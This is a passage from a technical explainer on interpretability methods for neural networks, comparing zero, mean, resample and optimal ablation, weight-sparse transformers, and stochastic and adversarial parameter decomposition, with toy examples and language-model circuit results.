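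Christensen and Smith's toy induction model illustrates the division by position. In its training sequences, a special token appears twice, and the model has to predict which token followed it the first time. In the first layer, the token after the first special token attends back to it. In the second layer, the final special token attends to that following token and copies its identity. The decomposition assigned importance to query subcomponents at the destinations and to key and value subcomponents mostly at the sources. Each matrix needed one subcomponent, except the second layer's value matrix, which had 11 and used about five at a time. Christensen and Smith attribute the larger number to the information being copied, because the model has to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

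An activation intervention can also cut a single connection. In one experiment, withholding positional information from the following token's query, while leaving the special token's key intact, reduced that token's attention to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09. Removing positional information from the residual stream would have affected the keys as well.

### Neurons

In an MLP neuron, one can ablate either the input weights or the output weights. The neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream, adds a bias b and applies a nonlinear function f. It then multiplies its output weights by the result and adds them to the stream.

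Zeroing a neuron's output weights removes its contribution, just as zeroing its activation would. Zeroing its input weights cuts its connections from all earlier components, but the neuron still outputs f(b), the activation function applied to its bias. The table shows the difference for a neuron whose input weights contribute 2 and whose activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

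| Bias | Normal activation | Effective activation after zeroing output weights | Activation after zeroing input weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With GELU, zeroing a neuron's input weights leaves its activation at f(b), which is nonzero for any nonzero bias b. For example, it is 0.84 for a bias of 1 and −0.16 for a bias of −1. This value is the same on every input, so zeroing the input weights is equivalent to patching in the constant f(b). It tests whether the neuron's response to its input matters, whereas zeroing the output weights also removes any constant that later layers depend on. For the two ablations to agree, the experimenter also has to zero the bias, which works only if f(0) = 0, as is the case for ReLU and GELU.

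A learned subcomponent of an MLP's input matrix usually writes to many neurons, and it does so before the nonlinearity, so deleting it can switch a neuron on. If two subcomponents contribute 1 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron with no bias, the neuron outputs 0, and deleting the second raises the output to 1. Deleting a subcomponent of the output matrix only subtracts its own term from the MLP's output.

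### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, a single weight is rarely worth ablating. Each neuron of the four-layer model takes input from all 768 coordinates of the residual stream, and each coordinate mixes contributions from many components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of looking for better components to ablate. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

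Each nonzero weight is an edge in a graph whose nodes are neurons, single channels of the query, key and value vectors, and single coordinates of the residual stream as one block reads or writes them. A route from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in another takes at least two edges, one that writes to a residual stream coordinate and one that reads from it. Zeroing either weight can also affect other routes through that coordinate, but a sparse model has few such routes.

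To find circuits, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double closing quotation mark. For each task, they trained a set of on/off masks, one per node, to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15. Each mask applied to all tokens and prompts, and they replaced a masked node's activation with its average over the pretraining data. The search therefore ablated activations, even though the edges are weights. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to prune edges directly, but removing whole nodes was computationally simpler.

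At equal loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a necessity test as well as a sufficiency test.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key and the second as a value, which copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Deleting these neurons and channels would therefore also cut the other 32 edges, which could matter for other text.

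A second circuit, which tracks how deeply a list is nested, could be tested without ablation. The circuit averages a signal over the whole context, so a very long list should dilute it. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on models trained on simple stories, but found that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the original model. Several of the problems follow from the effects described above:

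- In one circuit, pruning had removed all the query and key nodes of a head that originally attended to a name. The head now attended to all tokens equally, and the circuit worked only because its remaining value nodes responded almost exclusively to names.
- Some MLP nodes had lost all their inputs from the circuit and contributed only constants.
- Pruning shrank the stream, so the final normalisation magnified whatever was left. When Drori reused the divisors from the original run, circuits with the same loss became much larger.

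Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". These results weaken the case for treating small circuits as evidence of a mechanism. They don't fully apply to Gao and colleagues' work, because Drori mostly replaced masked activations with zero. Drori suspects that replacing them with averages would have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for an easy task.

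In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those positions. They counted the rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. A single weight is a rank-one piece that reads one coordinate and writes another, so the masking identity applies, and restoring the weight at chosen positions is equivalent to intervening on activations there.

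On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Drori's sparse model reached 9.6% and its dense counterpart 1.5%. The absolute rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same. One neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the method found a separate rule for each, some of them specific to one-, two- or three-digit numbers. Ablating the whole neuron would have hidden these differences. The rules describe when a weight matters but give little information about what it does.

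Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a trained dense model and approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each resulting unit is a rank-one matrix that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. In tests on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, the circuits generally needed fewer edges than those from other decompositions that approximated the original matrix equally well.

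The product only approximates the original matrix, so these ablations test a slightly different network. The errors accumulate when many matrices are replaced at once, and Yan and colleagues had to retrain the nonzero entries to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2-small. A circuit with few edges may still be hard to read in a dense model, because the residual stream coordinates at either end of each edge can still mix many unrelated features.

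## What to put in place of a removed component

Deleting a subcomponent sets its inner activation to zero, but an experimenter who works on activations can insert any number r. The layer's output then becomes

(W − U_c V_c^T) a + r U_c

The first term is the output with the subcomponent deleted, and the second is a vector along its write direction, so every replacement amounts to deleting the subcomponent and adding that vector. If r is the same on every input, the vector is constant and a fixed edit can add it to the layer's bias. If r changes from run to run, no fixed edit has the same effect.

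In the two-component example, the input a = (2, 1) gives h_1 = 2 and h_2 = 1, and the output is (3, 1). Zeroing h_1 changes the output to (1, 1). If h_1 averages 1 over some dataset, mean ablation gives (2, 1), the same result as deleting subcomponent 1 and adding U_1 = (1, 0) to the bias.

Resampling is harder to reproduce in the weights. A donor with h_1 = −1 gives the output (0, 1). To turn h_1 = 2 into −1, the mask would have to be −1/2, which is outside the range from 0 to 1. On an input with h_1 = 4, the mask would have to be −1/4, and on an input with h_1 = 0 no mask works. Deleting the subcomponent and subtracting U_1 from the bias reproduces this donor's effect on every input. But resample ablation draws a new donor for each run, so it is equivalent to a random bias, and no single edited network reproduces it.

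A partial mask can match mean ablation on one input and differ on another. If the mean of h_1 is 1, mean ablation always gives 1, while a mask of 1/2 gives 1 when h_1 = 2 and −0.5 when h_1 = −1. Li and Janson call a replacement a *total ablation* if the inserted value is independent of the input, as it is for zero, mean and resample ablation. A mask between 0 and 1 is only a partial ablation, and so is a patch from a matched donor, which shares most of the input's features. Partial and total ablations can still identify the same parts as important. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) found that, in an image classifier, importance estimates learned by halving activations also predicted the effects of zeroing them.

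The equivalence between mean ablation and a bias edit also assumes the same mean at every token position. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, which a single bias vector can't reproduce. They also don't ablate the first position, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant. Deleting a subcomponent from the weights removes its contribution at every position, including the first.

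### Zero and the mean

Zero and mean ablation differ in whether they keep a component's average contribution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference dataset and a deviation specific to the input. Zeroing removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. Deleting a subcomponent therefore tests whether the network needs its contribution, including any constant part that later layers depend on.

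Removing that constant can push the network into states it never normally reaches. Suppose an inner activation h_c lies between 8 and 12 on every input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(5 − h_c). This neuron normally always outputs 0, but zeroing h_c makes it output 5, a value that later layers never received from it in training.

According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zero is typically outside the normal range of activations unless training included a form of layer dropout, which switches off random layers. Li and Janson point out that training with dropout would make zero a more neutral value but would also produce a different network, probably with more redundancy and less specialised components.

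*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows roughly how much the constant part matters for *latents*, the units that sparse dictionary learning finds in activations. To a first approximation, the effect of zeroing a latent is its activation times the output's sensitivity to it. Averaged over inputs, this product equals the mean activation times the mean sensitivity, plus the covariance between the two. With mean ablation, only the covariance remains. The covariance was the larger term in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2, 34% and 39% for two Gemma 2 models, and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. So in three of the four models, most of the estimated effect of zeroing usually came from the constant part. Latents usually can't be negative, so these figures may overstate the problem for inner activations, which can have either sign.

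A different drawback of mean ablation is that it requires a dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt has the same grammatical form, a component that processes this form keeps most of its contribution. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but a component that can be ablated with little harm on such a dataset may still be essential on other text.

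### Resampling and causal scrubbing

The case for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), a method for testing hypotheses about how a network implements a behaviour. It treats a component as unimportant if the network does not depend on which of the component's activations occurs with which input, though the network may still depend on the activations having their usual distribution. Resampling tests this directly, because it keeps the distribution and breaks the link to the current input. The stronger claim that later layers never use the activations is almost never true, since it would mean that replacing them with huge numbers changes nothing.

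Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to a whole hypothesis. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D checks whether either condition holds, and C is irrelevant. The experimenter can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm makes all such replacements, working back from the output, and measures how much of the original performance remains. Even a random bias cannot reproduce the replacement of A, because the current input determines which activations can be substituted.

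The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* makes three objections to zero and mean ablation:

- The mean may itself be a value that the component never takes, for example when its activations form a ring around an empty centre.
- The effect on performance can be arbitrary. If a model happens to predict larger numbers when a component is at its mean, mean ablation looks harmful on data where the model already guesses too high and helpful where it guesses too low.
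- A constant removes variation that the model may rely on. Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses modules 1 and 2, but switches to module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. Zeroing module 2 activates the backup, so module 2 looks unimportant. Resampling it damages performance and reveals that the model was using it.

The third objection applies to weights as well, since deleting module 2's output weights would activate the same backup.

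Resampling needs activations from many donor inputs. *The Hydra Effect* explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling inserts many different ones and averages their effects. Both methods give the same average output if everything downstream is linear, but a nonlinear function of an average generally differs from the average of the function's outputs.

### Optimal ablation

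Li and Janson object that resampling not only deletes information about the current input but also inserts information about another one. They call the insertion *spoofing*. Suppose a classifier must distinguish two equally likely inputs and relies entirely on one component to do so. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, which measures how much the missing information was worth. If the experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier can give the wrong label a probability of 1, and the resulting infinite loss overstates what the information was worth.

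Their alternative, *optimal ablation*, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on a random input X, M_A(X, a) is its output when component A has the value a, and L measures the difference between the two. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

The constant a* has the smallest expected loss of any constant, and no total ablation can do better. A total ablation inserts a value that is independent of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the expected losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

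Suppose the toy example's dataset has three equally common inputs, with h_1 equal to 2, 2 and −1 and h_2 always equal to 1. A later neuron subtracts 2 from the layer's first output coordinate and applies ReLU, so it normally outputs 1, 1 and 0. The table shows the average squared change in the neuron's output under each of the four replacements.

| Replacement for h_1 | Layer output | Average squared change | Equivalent operation on the weights |
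| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | (1, 1) | 0.67 | Delete subcomponent 1 |
| Mean (1) | (2, 1) | 0.67 | Delete it and add U_1 to the bias |
| Resampled (2 or −1) | (3, 1) or (0, 1) | 0.44 | Delete it and add 2U_1 or −U_1, redrawn for each run |
| Optimal (5/3) | (2.67, 1) | 0.22 | Delete it and add (5/3)U_1 to the bias |

The mean does no better than zero here because both leave the neuron switched off. If everything downstream were linear, the mean would be the optimal constant for squared error. Resampling does twice as much damage as the optimal constant, because the inserted value varies independently of the correct one.

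Li and Janson compared the methods on a task in which GPT-2-small must identify which of two named people receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Optimal ablation gives a lower loss by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that the usual methods mostly measure the harm done by the inserted value.

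A comparison with matched donors, in which the experimenters changed only the names, gives better evidence that optimal ablation measures the right thing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was closest to the ranking from matched donors, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zeroing.

The replacement value also affects which circuits look good. With 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, an automated search for circuits of the same size found only 29% less loss than the manual circuit had. Under the other methods, it found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% less loss. Either the manual circuit was poor, or the values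 that the other methods inserted outside it raised its loss. Li and Janson favour the second explanation because the earlier researchers had studied the mechanism closely.

Because a* is a constant, optimal ablation with the same value at every position is equivalent to deleting the weights and training a bias to compensate. Some pruning methods already did this, though to make networks smaller rather than to measure importance. They multiply a block's output by a factor that training pushes towards zero and add a trained constant, so that only the constant remains when the factor reaches zero.

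The trained constant can also hide the model's dependence on a component. In the example with a backup module, the optimal value for module 2 may be the one that activates module 3. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for a task, though they think models rarely have such spare mechanisms for complex tasks. Resampling is the better test of whether a component is irrelevant, because values that carry no relevant information should be interchangeable. If the component matters, optimal ablation gives a better estimate of how much.

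Researchers have not settled on one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation because it considered zero arbitrary. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads in a pilot test. It treated a large effect only as evidence that the model relies on those heads, as tested by removing them completely.

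The choice of replacement can change which interpretability method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for ranking a model's parts by importance. It tested each ranking by patching the lower-ranked parts from a donor, and then by zeroing them instead. Gradient-based methods that did well with patching did much worse with zeroing. Even the baseline score changed, from 0 to about 0.5 on one measure, which is the score expected by chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the performance metric and the reference distribution as choices that affect results but researchers often leave implicit.

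### Does ablating parameters avoid the choice?

Bushnaq and colleagues are right that an experimenter who ablates parameters doesn't have to choose a baseline, but only because deletion always uses zero.

Whether deleting a component acts like zero or mean ablation also depends on how the decomposition divides constant contributions between its components, even when the network computes the same function. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues note that biases can become an extra column of the weight matrix if each input gets an extra coordinate equal to 1. In the two-component example, the input becomes (2, 1, 1). If we change subcomponent 1's read direction to (1, 0, −1) and add U_1 to the bias column, the inner activation falls from 2 to 1, but the extra bias makes up the difference, so the layer still computes the same function. Deleting subcomponent 1 now gives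 (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), the same result as mean-ablating the original h_1.

The best defence of replacing a removed component with zero is that the decomposition can learn parts for which zero is a suitable baseline. In activation patching, the experimenter usually starts with fixed parts and chooses a value to insert, whereas parameter decomposition fixes the value and learns the parts. If a subcomponent has g_c = 0, training requires the output to stay the same when its contribution is scaled to any level between its normal size and zero, so the conclusion that the subcomponent is unimportant doesn't rest on zero alone.

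A separate component can also hold the constant contributions. Suppose ten subcomponents each add a constant that later layers always need, along with information that matters only occasionally. Deleting any of them would damage the model's output on every input, so all ten would always count as important. If one always-active component could hold all the constants, the other ten would be important only when their information mattered. Training penalises importance, so it favours this arrangement where the weights allow it. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues treat the biases as a component that is active on every input and don't decompose them further.

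This defence is convincing for the claim that a subcomponent can be removed on a given input, and it doesn't need a reference dataset to define removal. But it doesn't show that the subcomponent carries no relevant information. Suppose h_c is 5 when a sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. On a sentence without "not", every mask leaves h_c at 0, so the subcomponent counts as unimportant. Resampling could insert a 5 and reverse the model's interpretation of the sentence, which would show that the 0 was informative.

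Extending the masks beyond the range from 0 to 1 would cover more replacement values. The original stochastic method allowed slightly negative masks, but Bushnaq and colleagues later found that these made training unstable, and that preventing them mostly stopped subcomponents from splitting spuriously when the importance penalty was too high. A wider range would also leave h_c = 0 unchanged.

The choice of baseline matters most for subcomponents that count as important, because training never tests their complete removal. Deleting one to measure its effect uses zero as the baseline, and replacing it with its mean or a resampled value might give a different result. In the bracket-closing case study, for example, the drop in the correct bracket's probability after five subcomponents are deleted combines the loss of information about the prompt with the loss of their average contribution.

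## Random and worst-case masks on weight components

An experimenter can test whether a subcomponent matters on one input by deleting it and rerunning the network. Parameter decomposition is harder because it must find the subcomponents and estimate their causal importance at the same time. It does this by running the network under many combinations of partial ablations during training. How the method picks those combinations determines what a causal importance of zero means.

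### How training finds causal importance

The stochastic method and its adversarial successor use the same basic loop. For each batch of inputs, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Run the original network, and record its output and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. From those activations, predict a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent.
3. Pick a number r_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent, and set its mask to m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
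4. Replace each weight matrix with the masked sum Σ_c m_c U_c V_c^T, and run the network again.
5. Adjust the vectors U_c and V_c and the predictor so that the second output moves closer to the first.

The formula in step 3 keeps every mask between g_c and 1, so an importance of 0.95 means the network should tolerate losing up to 5% of the subcomponent.

For language models, the distance between the two outputs is the *KL divergence*. It is zero when the two networks' probabilities match for every possible next token, and it grows as the masked network gives less probability to tokens that had high probability under the original network.

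Step 5 also penalises the importances through the sum Σ_c |g_c|^p, where p is a positive number. This penalty is needed because a predictor that always returned 1 would match the output perfectly. Training lowers each importance until lowering it further, which allows more ablation, would increase the output error by more than it reduced the penalty. A separate term keeps the unmasked sum of subcomponents close to W.

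Setting the masks equal to the importances would also remove any subcomponent with zero importance from the masked run, so training would get no signal about whether it was useful there. Christensen and Smith point out that a random r_c keeps switching such subcomponents partly on, so training can correct a wrong prediction.

The predictor has grown along with the networks being decomposed. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent its own tiny network, whose only input was the inner activation h_c. For the four-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices. Going by its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

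They also added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important, because some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when h_c was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two would not lower the ordinary penalty, because one of the halves would still be important whenever the original was. The new term is slightly larger for one subcomponent that is important half the time than for two that are each important a quarter of the time.

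### Why every combination has to be removable

Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit on some input and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both could have zero importance under a test that only deletes all the unimportant subcomponents together. But keeping the first and deleting the second raises the logit by 5, and in general masks m_1 and m_2 shift it by 5(m_1 − m_2). If both subcomponents have importance g, the largest possible shift is 5(1 − g). With a tolerance of 0.5, g would have to be at least 0.9, so both would count as important.

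The weaker test has a worse flaw, which can be illustrated with a network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 3 and a dataset of 100 inputs. Each input gets its own component of 3, with importance 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more component, of −297, is never important. The 101 components sum to 3, as they should. On any input, the single important component gives the right output by itself, and so do all 101 together. But if another input's component stays on alongside the important one, the weight becomes 6 and the output doubles.

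Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version, in which one makes up a component for each training input that reproduces the right output on that input, without examining the network's internals. A final component makes the sum of the components correct. The result is a lookup table of the training data, and it would fail on any new input. It passes a test that removes all unimportant components at once, but fails one that allows them to be on or off in any combination.

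The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, a network with both sets should be right on both inputs. In the single-weight example, however, combining the components for two inputs gives a weight of 6, which is wrong on both.

Networks trained to imitate activations can have a milder form of the same problem, in which a larger dictionary splits one feature into several. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and found that 57% of the smaller transcoder's latents had more than one close match in the larger one. They also compared two parameter decompositions, one with half the usual number of subcomponents and one with four times as many, and found that 2.7% of the smaller decomposition's subcomponents had more than one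 close match.

### Random and worst-case choices

Testing every combination is impossible, so the stochastic method draws each r_c uniformly between 0 and 1. One draw per training step was enough. Later versions also mask only a random subset of the matrices in each run. Christensen and Smith introduced this change for GPT-2-small to keep subcomponents from depending on the other decomposed layers being in a particular state.

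Random masks test the average case, where the shift can be far smaller than in the worst case. For the pair that adds and subtracts 5, the typical (root-mean-square) shift under random masks is about 2.04(1 − g). An importance of 0.76 keeps this shift within 0.5, whereas keeping the worst-case shift within 0.5 required 0.9. The gap widens with more subcomponents because random shifts mostly cancel out.

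The adversarial method therefore searches for the r_c values that do the most damage, using *projected gradient ascent*. Each step calculates how the divergence changes with each r_c, moves all of them in the direction that increases it, and clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. After a few steps, training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce the divergence under the resulting masks. The training loss still includes the random masks, partly to prevent average accuracy from falling as worst-case accuracy improves.

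When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they start a new search on each batch and use the same r_c for every text in it, so a combination is harmful only if it exposes a flaw that recurs across texts. Starting a new search each time would be too slow for training. There, they keep a separate value for each place in the batch and each token position, carry it over to the next batch, and update it with three search steps each time. They call this efficient but unprincipled, since the search could get stuck and make the decomposition look more robust than it is.

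The control was a decomposition trained without the adversarial loss but with otherwise identical settings. For this control, gradient ascent could find masks that did far more damage than random ones. The decomposition trained with the adversarial loss did better, especially at small r_c, where the unimportant subcomponents were almost completely deleted.

### Results on toy models

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues tested random masks on small networks with known mechanisms. In the network with five features in two dimensions and another with 40 features in 10, the learned subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns of the matrix (average cosine similarity 1.000). Their lengths averaged 99.3% and 101.0% of the true lengths, compared with about 90% for the older attribution-based method. The older method shrank the weights by penalising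 their size directly, whereas the importance penalty only affects how low the masks can go.

A harder network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function shared neurons with others. The method split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, and each used its neurons in almost the same proportions as the original network. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents were important for the same input, and when it was too strong, importances that should have been 1 fell well below that and the masked network's output got worse.

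The method also recovered the mechanisms of a network that spread 102 such functions over three MLP layers, whereas the older method had worked poorly with more than two layers. But the results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions were slightly too large, and the researchers don't know why.

Matching the output does not guarantee that the intermediate steps match. In Christensen and Smith's toy induction model, the output error was about 0.0001, but the attention pattern diverged from the original by 0.385 in the first layer and only 0.002 in the second. This is probably because their loss covered only the final token's prediction, so the first layer's attention at irrelevant positions could change without increasing the loss.

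### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues started the decomposition of the four-layer language model with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. An average of 205 are important at each token position, with 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth. The table shows the model's loss under different masks, all without the remainder matrices, and the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached that loss.

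| Masks | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks 1 | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random between g_c and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| 1 if g_c is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Equal to g_c | 2.99 | 9% |
| 1 if g_c is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8% |

Random masks do less harm than setting each mask to its importance, since on average they leave an unimportant subcomponent half on. Training also included random masks but not the masks in the last three rows. Bushnaq and colleagues left those out because they would make almost perfect scores trivial to achieve without capturing any more of the model's computation. A predictor that reads the whole text could probably pass the answer to the masked model through the pattern of importances. Christensen and Smith did train with masks equal to the importances, alongside random ones, because this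 helped training converge.

Under worst-case masks, the divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model gives the tokens that the original would predict about 44% of their original probability, as a geometric average, and its text is not entirely nonsensical. At 40.2, it retains almost nothing of the original predictions. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore destroys the model's output.

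Training on so many kinds of ablation limits how much the loss rises when replaced layers feed into one another. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to replace all four MLPs, giving each one the original model's activations as input. The best of them raised the loss by only 0.18 in that setting, but the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when each transcoder instead received the earlier replacements' outputs. The parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings.

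However, the masks don't determine a unique set of subcomponents. Between decompositions trained with different random seeds, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. The average was 0.13 for untrained vectors and 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with their usual training. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many equally faithful decompositions may exist.

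### Predicting "her"

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and optimised new importances for this prompt alone. The loss rewarded a high probability for "her" and penalised importance. Only subcomponents that were already important on the prompt could stay in the circuit.

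They did this twice, once with each mask set to its subcomponent's importance, which left six subcomponents, and once with random and worst-case masks, which left 150. They then tested both circuits under all three kinds of mask. The table shows the probability of "her".

| Circuit | Masks equal to importances | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
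| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to interpret. Four subcomponents form a route from "princess" that appears to carry the information that the subject is female. Two are in the first MLP, one is in the value matrix of the last attention layer, and one is in that layer's output matrix, which writes at the position of "lost". Ablating the output subcomponent in the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other two subcomponents are in the third MLP, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works for "The lady lost her crown".

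The circuit fails under worst-case masks, although judging by its first two scores it seems to explain the prediction completely, with the rest of the model only interfering. The six subcomponents can produce "her" on their own, but they can't suppress other routes through the model that make different words more likely. Pruning with random masks alone gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which also scored below 0.0005 under worst-case masks.

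Small circuits often do better than the full model, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that these circuits are unfaithful. This is weak evidence, because the larger circuit of 150 subcomponents also gives "her" a probability of 1.000 under two kinds of mask. The loss rewarded the highest possible probability for "her", not a match with the original model's 0.586. The larger circuit's worst-case score of 0.443 is somewhat optimistic, since the researchers used the same four-step search to select its subcomponents. Even so, the score is below 0.586, so the larger circuit is incomplete too.

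The matching prompt about a prince gave similar results. The model predicts "his" with probability 0.512, and the 160-subcomponent circuit still predicts it with probability 0.383 under worst-case masks. The circuit shares 95 subcomponents with the princess circuit at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost" but not those that carry femaleness. A six-subcomponent version again works only without worst-case masks. Its subcomponents respond to both male and female contexts, and running the princess prompt with them produces "his". The model may therefore default to a male pronoun.

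### Closing a bracket

For the bracket prompt "< u , v", the circuit that survives worst-case masks has 158 subcomponents. The two with the largest direct contributions to the prediction are in the output matrices of the last two MLPs. In the full model, ablating the fourth-layer subcomponent lowers the closing bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, ablating the third-layer one lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The lost probability goes mostly to other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis, so the ablation removes information about which kind of bracket is open but not about whether one is open.

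The attention layers differ in importance. Ablating the circuit's third-layer attention outputs at "v" reduces the probability to 0.02, while ablating those in the fourth layer, except for one that is always active, reduces it only to 0.498. The third-layer ablation also raises the probability of a closing parenthesis from 0.079 to 0.279.

This case also allows a direct check on the masks. Ablating the circuit's five second-layer attention outputs in the full model leaves a probability of only 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same five from the circuit, masks equal to the importances still gave a probability of about 1.000, so the five seemed irrelevant. Worst-case masks gave 0.021, close to the full model's result. This supports worst-case masks better than the pronoun scores do, because nobody optimised the ablation used for comparison.

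### Earlier circuit searches and the limits of robustness

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier work on finding circuits with masks is probably unfaithful. Those methods learn a mask for each part of the network and use it directly as the ablation. These methods don't test whether leaving the discarded parts partly on makes a difference, which it shouldn't if those parts are unimportant. The masks also usually cover a whole dataset and apply to neurons, heads or single weights instead of learned components.

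A few prompts in one small model are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the conclusion fits with Drori's finding that pruning a weight-sparse model could produce a small circuit even for a nonsense task. A circuit that works after everything else is removed passes a sufficiency test, but this doesn't show that the discarded parts play no role in the full model.

Requiring robustness to every mask would be too strict, however. When a network computes in superposition, the circuits that are inactive on a given input each add a little interference. Suppose 1,000 inactive subcomponents affect a logit, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01. Normally these effects cancel, and random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.09. A worst-case search can delete all the subcomponents with negative effects and keep all those with positive effects, which shifts the logit by 5. To pass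 this test, many subcomponents would have to count as important even though the network hardly uses them.

The main reason for using the same r_c across a batch is that interference differs from text to text, so a combination of values that exploits it on one text should do little on the others. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for circuits on a single prompt, they had no other texts to share the values with, so they let gradient ascent control only the subcomponents that were important on the prompt and masked the rest at random.

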